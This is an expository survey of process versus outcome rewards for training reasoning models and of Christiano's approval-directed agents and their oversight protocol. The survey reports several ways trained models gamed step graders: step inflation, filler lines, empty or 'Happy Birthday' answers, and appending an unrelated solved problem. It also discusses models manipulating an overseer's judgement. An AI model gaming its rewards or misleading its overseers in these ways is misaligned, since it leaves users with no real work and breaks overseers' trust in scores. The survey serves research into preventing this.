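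Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to the difficulty of locating the error in a wrong solution. On hard problems, most solutions contain an error somewhere, so a grader learns little from being told that another solution is wrong and much more from being told where it went wrong. They also think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference between step labels and answer labels. Lightman and colleagues found that a few step labels did about as well as many answer labels, and that step labels did better once there were more of them.

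Lightman and colleagues found that, at least in mathematics, a grader trained on step labels is better at judging finished solutions than one trained on final answers. They never used a grader's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show what happens when a model is trained against such a grader.

Both studies also used problems whose answers a computer can check, and gave labellers either a reference solution (Uesato and colleagues) or the final answer (Lightman and colleagues). Lightman and colleagues also used the answers to choose which solutions to label. They favoured wrong solutions that their current grader rated highly, and estimated from the smaller models that this kind of selection makes labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Neither study shows how well people can judge steps when nobody knows the result. Uesato and colleagues expect sound steps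 and good results to go together less reliably outside mathematics, where behaviour like manipulating a user may improve the measured result.

### Labels from people, continuations and other models

Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for cheaper ones. *PRO-Step* (2026) traces one popular method to two systems from 2024, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. To label a step, the developer has a model finish the solution from that point $K$ times and records the share of attempts that reach the right answer:

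$$\hat c_t = \frac{\text{number of continuations with the right answer}}{K}$$

This label is a percentage, whereas human labels are usually 0 or 1. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains its grader to predict the percentage directly.

If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, $\hat c_t$ estimates the value function at that point in the solution, under the policy of the model that writes the continuations. It is therefore a form of outcome reward. The line about "2 days in a day" would score nearly 100%, because the right answer is already written down. The first step of a sound but difficult method would score close to 0 if the model can't complete the method. The developer also needs a way to check final answers to calculate the label, so the label doesn't help when results are hard to observe.

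*AutoPSV* (2024) avoids generating the continuations. It trains a grader on final answers and argues that the grader's score for a partial solution estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. If the score falls by more than a set proportion after a step, the method labels the step as a mistake. Although the method labels individual steps, all of its information still comes from outcomes.

The third source is a model's own judgement of whether a step is valid. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times without seeing the right answer, and took a majority vote on each step. They trained a smaller process reward model on the results. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first mistake in a solution, the smaller model scored 67.5 out of 100, compared with 63.9 for a grader trained on single checks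 and 61.9 for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

The trained grader scored slightly lower, at 66.4, when the checking model was shown the right answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that the checker then tended to approve flawed steps in solutions with the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions with a wrong one. They also labeled 788 steps blind, and their labels agreed with the majority vote 89% of the time and with a single check 76% of the time.

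They also used a process reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for right answers. However, the reward was the process reward model's final judgement of the whole solution, which it gave after explaining its judgement of each step. On three of the benchmarks, Rahman and colleagues also tried using the step judgements to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce. One version raised the average from 41.1% to 44.0%, but the model being trained exploited another version, which therefore did worse than the final judgement alone. All of these tests were in mathematics, so the evidence that the labels work depends on known answers, even though the labels themselves don't.

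### What totals reveal about steps

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that, in an important class of cases, one score for a long run contains enough information to learn from, contrary to a common argument for step labels.

Suppose every run has $H$ steps and each step earns a true reward. Under process supervision the learner gets the reward for each step, and under outcome supervision it gets only the total. From the totals, the learner can still look for step rewards that add up to match the data. If steps X and Y together earn 5 points, Y and Z earn 4, and X and Z earn 3, then X must be worth 2 points, Y 3 and Z 1. Once it has estimated the step rewards, the learner can use any algorithm designed for them.

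How well this works depends on coverage, meaning how often the recorded runs visited the situations that a new policy would visit. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two policies:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

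Suppose a job has 20 steps with two options at each, and the state records only the step number. The data come from choosing at random, and the new policy always picks the first option. Then $C$ is 1/0.5 = 2. If the data had to cover whole runs, the ratio would be $2^{20}$, because only about one random run in a million matches the new policy at every step. Researchers had thought that learning from totals required this much stricter kind of coverage.

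Jia and colleagues prove that the first kind is enough. With $N$ recorded runs, the error in the new policy's estimated return is at most on the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with $H^3$, so doubling the length of the job multiplies it by eight. This is what it means for outcome supervision to be no harder "up to polynomial factors". The extra cost can be large, but it doesn't grow exponentially.

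The proof works because errors in the estimated step rewards have to cancel out. Suppose a robot can enter a room by two routes and leave by two others, and the data include all four combinations. If the estimate for one way in is 1 point too high, the estimates for both ways out must be 1 point too low to keep the totals right. The estimate for the other way in must then also be 1 point too high. Such errors amount to giving the room a potential, which doesn't change which policy is best.

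Jia and colleagues conclude that if step feedback works better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness in the algorithms for learning from outcomes. The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion for language models. When a model writes text, the state is everything it has written so far. The last state therefore contains the whole run, and the coefficient in the 20-step example goes back up to a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. Learning from step rewards needs the same coverage, so the comparison still holds, but the guarantees become too weak to be very informative about either method.

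The theorem also assumes that the total is measured correctly. If the overseer misjudges outcomes, the learner will divide up the wrong total. The theorem's "step rewards" are parts of that total, whereas human labels mark whether a step is valid. If only a right final answer counts, every earlier step has a true reward of zero, so seeing those rewards would add no information, but a label marking line 4 as false would. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines process supervision in terms of such validity labels and points out that without them, a learner can detect a bad step only from its effect on outcomes. So the theorem refutes the argument that totals carry too little information, but it doesn't show that labelling steps is a waste of money.

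### Advantages work as step rewards, values may not

Developers who estimate step labels from continuations also have to decide what to pay for. They could pay the value after each step or the change in value that the step brings about, which is its advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy $\mu$ are safe to use. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, and $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ is its return when the rewards are $\mu$'s advantages, then

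$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

This is potential-based shaping with $V^\mu$ as the potential, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Values don't have this guarantee. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the learner first chooses between two methods, B and C, and then carries out the chosen method well or badly. The model that writes the continuations always carries out either method badly, so under that model B has a value of 0 and C has a value of 1/2.

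| What the learner does | True return | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, badly | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, badly | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximises the sum of values picks C and loses a third of a point. The values count C's success twice, once when the learner chooses C and again when it carries C out. This is the same mistake as rewarding a robot for holding a full bucket.

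The guarantee for advantages applies only if the learner adds them up over the whole run. A learner that considers only its next reward would choose C here too, because C has an advantage of 1/2 and B has an advantage of 0. Such a learner needs advantages calculated on the assumption that the work after each step is competent.

### Why reasoning models trained on answers

Despite Lightman and colleagues' results, the developers of several prominent reasoning models went back to checking answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, recommends rule-based checks wherever possible because they are hard to exploit. A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason with rewards only for correct answers and for following a format. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and training reinforced those that scored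 above the group's average, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

DeepSeek used no learned grader for steps or answers in reasoning tasks. It had found that models exploit such graders in large-scale training, and retraining the graders takes computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's report on its early attempt to use process reward models, which it abandoned. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also suspected that making models reason in human ways would keep them from finding better ways.

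This argument depends on the task. A program can check the answer to a competition problem almost perfectly and with little computation, so a learned grader adds a weakness and only a modest amount of extra information. For tasks like creative writing, where no such check exists, DeepSeek used learned reward models despite the risk. By late 2025, DeepSeek researchers were calling rewards for correct answers the conventional approach to mathematical reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) still describes using process reward models as the main source of reward as problematic.

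### Proofs brought step checking back

A proof has no final answer to check, because the statement to prove is already known. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as valid. They therefore trained a verifier that lists a proof's problems and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored the first set of training proofs.

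Shao and colleagues first rewarded the verifier for matching the experts' scores. If a proof deserved 0.5, a verifier that scored it 0.5 could get full reward even if it reported a flaw that didn't exist, so they trained another model to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating, and the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

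The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Its reward is based 76% on the verifier's score for the proof and 24% on the accuracy and honesty of its self-assessment. In the last two rounds of training, repeated automatic checks replaced the human labels. Using a lot of computing power at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

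The verifier reads every step but gives the whole proof a single score, so this isn't strictly process supervision. Using a single score avoids the need to define a step, and the learner can't raise its score by splitting its work into more steps. But the score doesn't directly identify which step was wrong.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) returns to labelling individual steps, using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes each step in both ordinary language and Lean's formal language, without seeing whether Lean accepts it. The method labels the steps before the first failure "correct" and the rest "incorrect". A second model then tries to discard proofs that failed only because of an error in the formal version. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotation.

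A small grader trained on these labels graded every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs. The same model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels did so in 60.3%. The Lean-trained grader was also better at judging olympiad proofs from another source, but worse on ProcessBench (74.9 against 83.0). Another AI model reviewed 60 steps that the training labels marked as faulty, drawn from the two most common types of mathematical error, and judged 26 of them to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of these cases to formal slips that the filter missed.

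If a model writes its whole proof in a formal language, a checker can supply the rewards. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for a complete proof with Lean's check of each formal step. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) extends formal checking to logic puzzles in ordinary language by making the model state, for each step, its conclusion, the earlier steps it depends on and the logical rule that connects them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that checks like these avoid the main weakness of process reward models, which are themselves learned and so can be fooled. But formal checks can confirm only what someone has expressed formally.

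Researchers have also built step graders for less formal work. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of laboratory protocols and cites similar graders for science and medicine. *PRO-Step* grades models that look things up as they reason, so its grader must check both a step's logic and whether the retrieved passages support it. Longer tasks, in which a model acts as an agent, are harder to grade this way. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers estimate correctness from the task's final outcome. The grades then depend on outcomes again, which step labels might have avoided.

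## How learners exploit rewards on steps

A step grader can be good at picking the best of many finished solutions and still be a bad source of rewards. A model trained on the grader's scores learns to write whatever the grader scores highly, including text unlike anything in the grader's training data.

Some exploits would work even if the grader judged every step correctly, because they depend only on how the developer combines the scores.

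### Too many steps, or only one

In one version of their training, Rahman and colleagues combined the grader's verdict on the whole solution with the share of steps that were correct. If the grader approved $k$ of $n$ steps and its verdict was $y$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the reward was

$$0.4 \times \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \times y.$$

The model learned to break easy work into many tiny steps, which Rahman and colleagues call step inflation. If a solution has four steps and one is wrong, the share of correct steps is 3/4. Splitting each of the three correct steps into five raises the share to 15/16, although the mistake is still there. One of their problems is to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. Early in training, the model solved it in 19 steps. Later it took 39, and in one of the new steps it just stated that 97 was "another number" in the same base.

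Their most accurate method reinforced only the correct steps of approved solutions and discouraged only the incorrect steps of rejected ones. Unless they penalised extra steps, this method also led to step inflation, partly because the grader found few of the mistakes in very long solutions.

Another method had the opposite effect. Without a step penalty, the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. In a solution with $K$ steps, each correct step earned $1/K$ and each incorrect step $-1/K$. Training then compared each step's reward with the average over all steps in all solutions to the same problem. Suppose one solution has 20 correct steps and another does the same work in one correct step. The 20 steps earn 0.05 each and the single step earns 1, so the average over all 21 steps is about 0.095. This part of the reward therefore discourages all 20 short steps and strongly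 reinforces the long one.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used a similar comparison. For every step in a solution, they subtracted the average step reward of other solutions, so solutions with more steps lost more. The model ended up writing each solution as one enormous step, which defeats the purpose of grading step by step.

### Sums, averages and minimums

Suppose a grader scores each step from 0 to 1. An honest solution has three easy steps that score 0.9 each and one hard step that scores 0.5. The model could add 20 filler lines that score 0.6 each, or split the easy steps into 12 tiny ones that score 0.98 each. It could also stop after a harmless opening line that scores 0.9.

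| What the model writes | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Honest solution with filler | 15.2 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Honest solution with easy steps split | 12.3 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| Opening line only | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores rewards filler, averaging them rewards splitting steps, and taking the minimum rewards stopping before the hard part. The honest solution doesn't score highest under any of the three methods. Which solution does depends on the scores. If the opening line scored 0.98, for example, it would also have the highest average. Checking the final answer would catch the model that stops early, but it wouldn't discourage filler or splitting.

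### Graders that respond to style

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The only reward was a step grader's score, and they ran the experiment with each of two public graders. They summarise the result as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two graders failed in different ways.

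The first, from Skywork, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so its score for the last step served as the reward. This score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The model being trained had learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 points gained, or 43%. The other 57% came from content that the grader rewarded, but accuracy stayed near zero, so better mathematics can't explain most of it.

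The second grader, from Qwen, looks for the first error, so the reward was the lowest score of any step of the solution. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The model answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so there was no error for the grader to find.

Tests on ordinary solutions would have missed the style problem. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded such solutions, the average score fell by only 0.01 with the Qwen grader and 0.02 with a larger version of the Skywork grader. They got more warning from deleting the question and leaving only the solution. Average scores fell by just 0.07 and 0.20, although no one can tell whether a solution answers a question they haven't seen. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) also cites evidence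 that trained step graders do worse than general-purpose language models on material unlike their training data. Training a model against a grader tends to produce such material.

These runs may exaggerate the danger. A model this small can solve very few AIME problems, so exploiting the grader was almost the only way to raise its score. A stronger model could also earn reward by getting better at mathematics, at least for a while.

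A grader can also give credit for solving the wrong problem. When Rahman and colleagues based rewards only on the grader's final verdict and set no rules about format, models learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated one that they could solve. One model answered 2.5 to a question about walking speeds whose correct answer was 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix and got full marks. Accuracy on two sets of test problems fell to near zero. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by allowing only one answer and no text after it.

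### Correct steps that do nothing

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, rewarded models for both answers and steps. A right answer earned 5 points, and the grader gave each step up to 1 point. Step points had no total limit, so six filler steps that scored 0.9 each were worth more than a right answer.

When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", which scored 0.98, 0.96 and 0.93. It kept adding steps until it had collected about 146 points. Some later steps in such solutions were a single word or an emoji.

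Gao and colleagues' labeling method may have encouraged this. They counted a step as correct if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. A filler step passes this test easily because it doesn't make the right answer any harder to reach.

They tried two remedies. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $p_k$ and replaces any positive result with zero:

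$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and one that scores 0.5 loses 0.4. Neither filler nor good work can earn a positive reward for a step, so only the reward for a right answer gives the model a reason to risk a difficult one. If nobody could check the answer, the model would get the same reward for a harmless opening line as for a perfect solution.

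The second remedy, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step earns nothing except the reward for a right answer. The table gives the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the MATH test problems:

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Right answers | 30.6% |
| Right answers and step scores | 11.2% |
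| Right answers and step scores, with Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and step scores, with Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers and step scores, with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure comes from the first of five passes through the training problems, because performance got much worse later. Clip and Delta prevented the damage, but using both improved results by less than 1 point over rewarding right answers alone. The benefit was also small for stronger models. On one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using both did slightly worse than rewarding right answers alone (76.0% against 76.4%).

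Simpler corrections were less reliable. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with repeated or meaningless lines and compared the rewards. Dividing the reward by the number of steps, or deducting a fixed penalty for each step, could still give some padded solutions a higher reward than the originals. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more elaborate correction, in which a trained model estimates the grader's bias towards length and sets the penalty for each step.

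### What paying for differences cures

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. Delta gives the first step 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, the second 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, the third 0.8 and the fourth 0. These rewards add up to 0.9, the first step's score, because the second and third scores cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. A hundred filler steps after the first would therefore leave the total at 0.9. The step rewards can never total more than 1 point, too little to outweigh the 5 points for a right answer.

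However, Delta doesn't share shaping's guarantee. Shaping subtracts the current value from the next one, while Delta subtracts the next score from the current one. Starting from any step before the last, Delta's rewards add up to that step's own score. Training adjusts a step according to the rewards from that step onwards, so the third step counts for 0.8. The second step's reward subtracts the same 0.8, but it comes too early to affect how training treats the third step.

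Delta trains each step on its own score and on whether the final answer is right, ignoring the scores of later steps. This stops the model from accumulating points through repetition, but a safe step that scores 0.98 still earns more reward than a difficult one that scores 0.6 if both leave the same chance of a right answer. Delta also doesn't correct for a grader that gives higher scores to a certain style.

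Two papers from 2026 take different approaches to rewarding changes in potential. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model, requires the potential to be zero at the end so that these rewards can't change which policy is best. Its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere, leaving only the reward for the final result. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, deliberately gives up this guarantee. It rewards changes in a progress score and lets the agent keep the final score as reward, so an agent that gets halfway earns more than one that gets nowhere. Undoing and redoing work still earns nothing, and any run that passes the final check outscores any run that fails. But an error in the final progress score now affects the return of a failed run.

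Giving a bonus only the first time an agent reaches a milestone also stops it from collecting the same reward repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that such a bonus can still change which run earns the most reward.

### Counting only the worst step

Cheng and colleagues blame the sum for much of the trouble. Developers who use a step grader to rank finished solutions usually take the minimum or the product of its scores, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes, but reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return for step $t$ is

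$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Their grader gives bad steps negative scores. Here is what happens to a solution with a mistake in its third step:

| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

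Training on the sum of step rewards strongly reinforces the opening of a wrong solution. In one example from Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the first three steps discussed how to approach the problem, and the next six tried to solve it but failed. Using the sum reinforced the discussion and discouraged the attempt, and models trained this way learned to think about problems without solving them.

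In one study, researchers trained three models on about 8,000 competition problems, using a grader trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. When they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. When they used the minimum step score instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The model's average on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% before training to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for right answers. It reached the same accuracy as that model in about 30% as many training steps.

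At step 270, however, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the grader's scores rose. Every run that used only the grader eventually had this problem. The models wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the grader processes text from left to right, so its score for such a line can't reflect whether a solution follows.

They then added a reward for right answers on a tenth of the problems. Training stayed stable, and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. But nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four, all three reward schemes averaged between 45% and 46%.

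Checking solutions against known answers didn't prevent every collapse either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for another model, it began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended with the right answer. Neither the answer check nor the grader penalized the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the answer reward from solutions that a detector flagged as repetitive helped little, because the model learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

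*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) tested the minimum again, using PURE's code and new graders. With a grader trained on the same human labels, all three models that Cheng and colleagues had used came to write empty or nearly empty responses, which the grader scored at about 0.65. One model collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. Adding right answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent any of the collapses, and one model collapsed sooner. This isn't an exact replication, because the grader was built on a different language model, but it suggests that the minimum and a few known answers aren't reliable protection.

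The paper's own grader was more resistant to reward hacking. It learned from a language model's estimates of where the first mistake in each solution was, rather than from human labels. Two of the three models finished training on its scores with no sign of reward hacking. After about 100 updates, the third began writing one correct step and then stopping.

To find out why the unsupervised grader was harder to exploit, the researchers used the conventional method to train another grader on the unsupervised grader's labels. The model stopped giving empty responses and instead learned to write its whole solution as one long step. Which exploit appears therefore seems to depend more on the pattern of labels than on the training method, though the researchers don't yet know exactly what makes the unsupervised labels safer.

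### Removing step rewards before they do harm

Developers can also use step scores early in training and then phase them out. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this on an agent that edits film trailers. One AI model scored each action, and another helped score the finished work. In one version of the 50-update training run, the step scores kept the same weight throughout, and in another their weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30.

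| Reward in training | Overall task score | Runs cut off before finishing | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Step scores at fixed weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Step scores phased out | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

When the step scores had a fixed weight, the agent inspected more film frames and corrected itself more often, both sensible things for an editor to do. But it kept gathering evidence until it ran out of time, and its step scores continued to rise after the quality of its work began to fall. Phasing out the step scores preserved much of the careful inspection and let the agent finish most of its jobs.

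The method helped mainly on the longest type of task, adding sound and transitions, where it raised the score from 0.201 with outcome rewards alone to 0.293. On the three shorter types, the agent did about as well with outcome rewards alone. The method also needs a usable outcome reward for the later updates. For the longest tasks, that reward came entirely from an AI judge, so an agent that trained for longer might have learned to exploit the judge instead.

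## Agents that do what their overseer would approve of

When training adds up step scores, a model can earn more by collecting them than by solving the problem. An agent that judges each action by itself gains nothing from collecting. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described such an agent in *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay on the website Arbital. The agent, Arthur, works for a human overseer called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate:

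$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Hugh's rating of } a \text{ after reflection}\big]$$

Christiano contrasts Arthur with a goal-directed agent, which has a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[U(\text{outcome}) \mid a\big]$$

Suppose a robot cleaning an office could finish sooner by propping open the fire doors. A goal-directed robot props them open if $U$ covers clean floors and time but accidentally omits fire safety. Arthur leaves them shut if it can predict that Hugh would object. Relying on Hugh's judgment is a handicap in chess, because Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, and those may not win.

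### Ratings that Hugh never gives

Arthur's rule depends on the rating Hugh would give, so Arthur needs only to predict that rating, and Hugh doesn't have to actually give it. Hugh can therefore oversee many agents at once. The imagined Hugh can also do things that would be far too impractical in reality, such as thinking for hours about a decision Arthur makes in a fraction of a second, consulting many assistants, or rating each small choice a chess program makes about which lines to explore.

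*After reflection* here means after a fairly modest amount of thought. Christiano suggests giving Hugh a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Much longer periods might produce strange answers, since a person who reflected for long enough might stop caring about the real world or decide that they live in a simulation. A forum comment titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates the idea with the game-playing program AlphaZero. Its network suggests a next move immediately, and a long search through possible continuations may change that choice. The move it prefers after the search is its short-term preference on reflection.

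Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings in several ways. If it can answer questions in ordinary language, it can ask itself how Hugh would rate each action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Otherwise, Hugh can occasionally rate an action, whether or not Arthur took it, and Arthur can learn from these examples to predict his other ratings. Christiano said in 2014 that he wouldn't use the version that learns from examples where the stakes were high.

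Hugh also has to rate sensibly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could instead rate actions by how bad the possible results are. If a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse 0 and a detour 0.995, Arthur takes the detour. Hugh could also give crossing a high rating only when Arthur has good reason to think the bridge is safe. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both.

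### Why this might be safer than a goal

To write a utility function over outcomes, designers would have to decide how good every possible future is. In *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), Christiano argues that this would take extreme reflection, since those futures may span billions of years and be as alien to us as our world would be to the first farmers. Rating an action requires much less. Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Its overseer, Hugh, can rate the choice without knowing where the diamond is, as long as he can work out which box is more likely to contain it, using at least the evidence and thinking time that the AI has.

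The designers also don't have to settle how the agent should handle tiny probabilities or infinite quantities until a decision depends on it. Even then, Hugh can reject an action if the theory behind it has obviously repugnant consequences. An agent with a fixed goal might never correct a mistake on these questions, because correcting it wouldn't serve the goal.

Christiano also expects errors to stay local. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do mediocre work, and someone will soon notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people would otherwise change the goal. In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano compares good behaviour to a target in the middle of a huge crater. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will still do things like ask the user what to do, which will eventually take it to the centre.

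This argument works best when each action is small. Moving a chair can do only limited damage, but running a program on the building's computers all weekend can do a great deal before Hugh rates another action.

The last advantage is that Arthur is easier to correct. A goal-directed agent that expects to do more good by running than by being off has a reason to keep running. Arthur shuts down if it predicts that Hugh would rate shutting down highly, even if it believes it could serve him better by continuing. The rule does not make Arthur value its own survival or its current way of making decisions. However, this safeguard depends on what Hugh would approve of. If he would approve of an exception in an emergency, Arthur will make it. Arthur may also make an exception Hugh never wanted if it predicts his approval wrongly.

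### The weaker of two abilities

The main drawback, which Christiano acknowledged, is that the agent, Arthur, takes an action only if it looks good to both him and his overseer, Hugh. Arthur's decisions can therefore be no better than the weaker of the two could make. If Arthur finds a brilliant queen sacrifice in chess but Hugh would see only a lost queen, Arthur doesn't play it.

He answers that Hugh doesn't have to judge alone or at Arthur's speed. He thinks it is fine for Hugh to take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds, as long as Hugh can evaluate it eventually. Hugh can also judge smaller steps. If Hugh would approve of every choice in a search for chess moves, the search may find moves that he could never have found or even understood.

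Above all, Hugh can get help from other approval-directed agents. Arthur might advise him while he rates, suggest a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor. The overseer and the agent would then improve together, starting from a person and a fairly weak machine. This requires each overseer to recognise a real improvement in the next. In 2016, Christiano knew of no research on this process.

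### A protocol with two learners

*Concrete approval-directed agents* (2016) turns the idea into a procedure. It uses two learning algorithms: A proposes actions, and B decides whether to challenge them. Each time the system has to act, it goes through these steps:

1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability, the system carries it out without any review and moves on.
2. In the other 1% of cases, B sees the proposal. If B doesn't challenge it, the system carries it out and B scores 0.
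3. If B challenges it, the system asks the human operator to judge both the proposal and the challenge.
4. The operator can start any number of other approval-directed agents to help look for faults. These helpers follow the same steps but never skip the review in step 2.
5. The operator gives A a score of 1 for a good proposal and −1 for a bad one, and scores B in the same way for the challenge.
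6. The system discards the proposal and asks A for a new one.

Out of 10,000 actions, about 100 reach B. If B challenges a tenth of those, the operator judges only 10. B gains on average from a challenge whenever the operator is more likely than not to agree with it, so B has no reason to make challenges the operator would probably reject. A learns only from proposals that the operator scored, so it learns to choose as if the operator would score every one.

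The other 9,900 actions go ahead unchecked. The protocol rarely stops a bad action, and protects people mainly by training A not to propose one. Christiano accepts that this is a problem where even a few failures would be catastrophic.

The scheme depends on three assumptions. The first is that A is nearly as good at explaining its proposals as at finding them. The second is that the operator, with help, can judge those explanations as well as the helpers could. The third is that A does not find bad proposals that survive criticism. The first may already be false for a system that flies a drone, because it is much easier to train the system on whether the drone stays up than to have it explain a particular motor command.

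The first two hopes are trivial to satisfy when the operator can see results clearly, since the operator can let the system try the task and score the result. They are hard to satisfy when the operator can't tell whether the system succeeded, when success takes a long time to show, or when trying the task would let the system interfere with the evaluation. These are also the cases where designers would most want to reward actions.

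### Proposals that persuade

Arthur's rule treats an action the same whether Hugh rates it highly because it is good or because its description misled him. Christiano concedes that training will favour actions that distort the operator's judgement merely by being looked at, and that some safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

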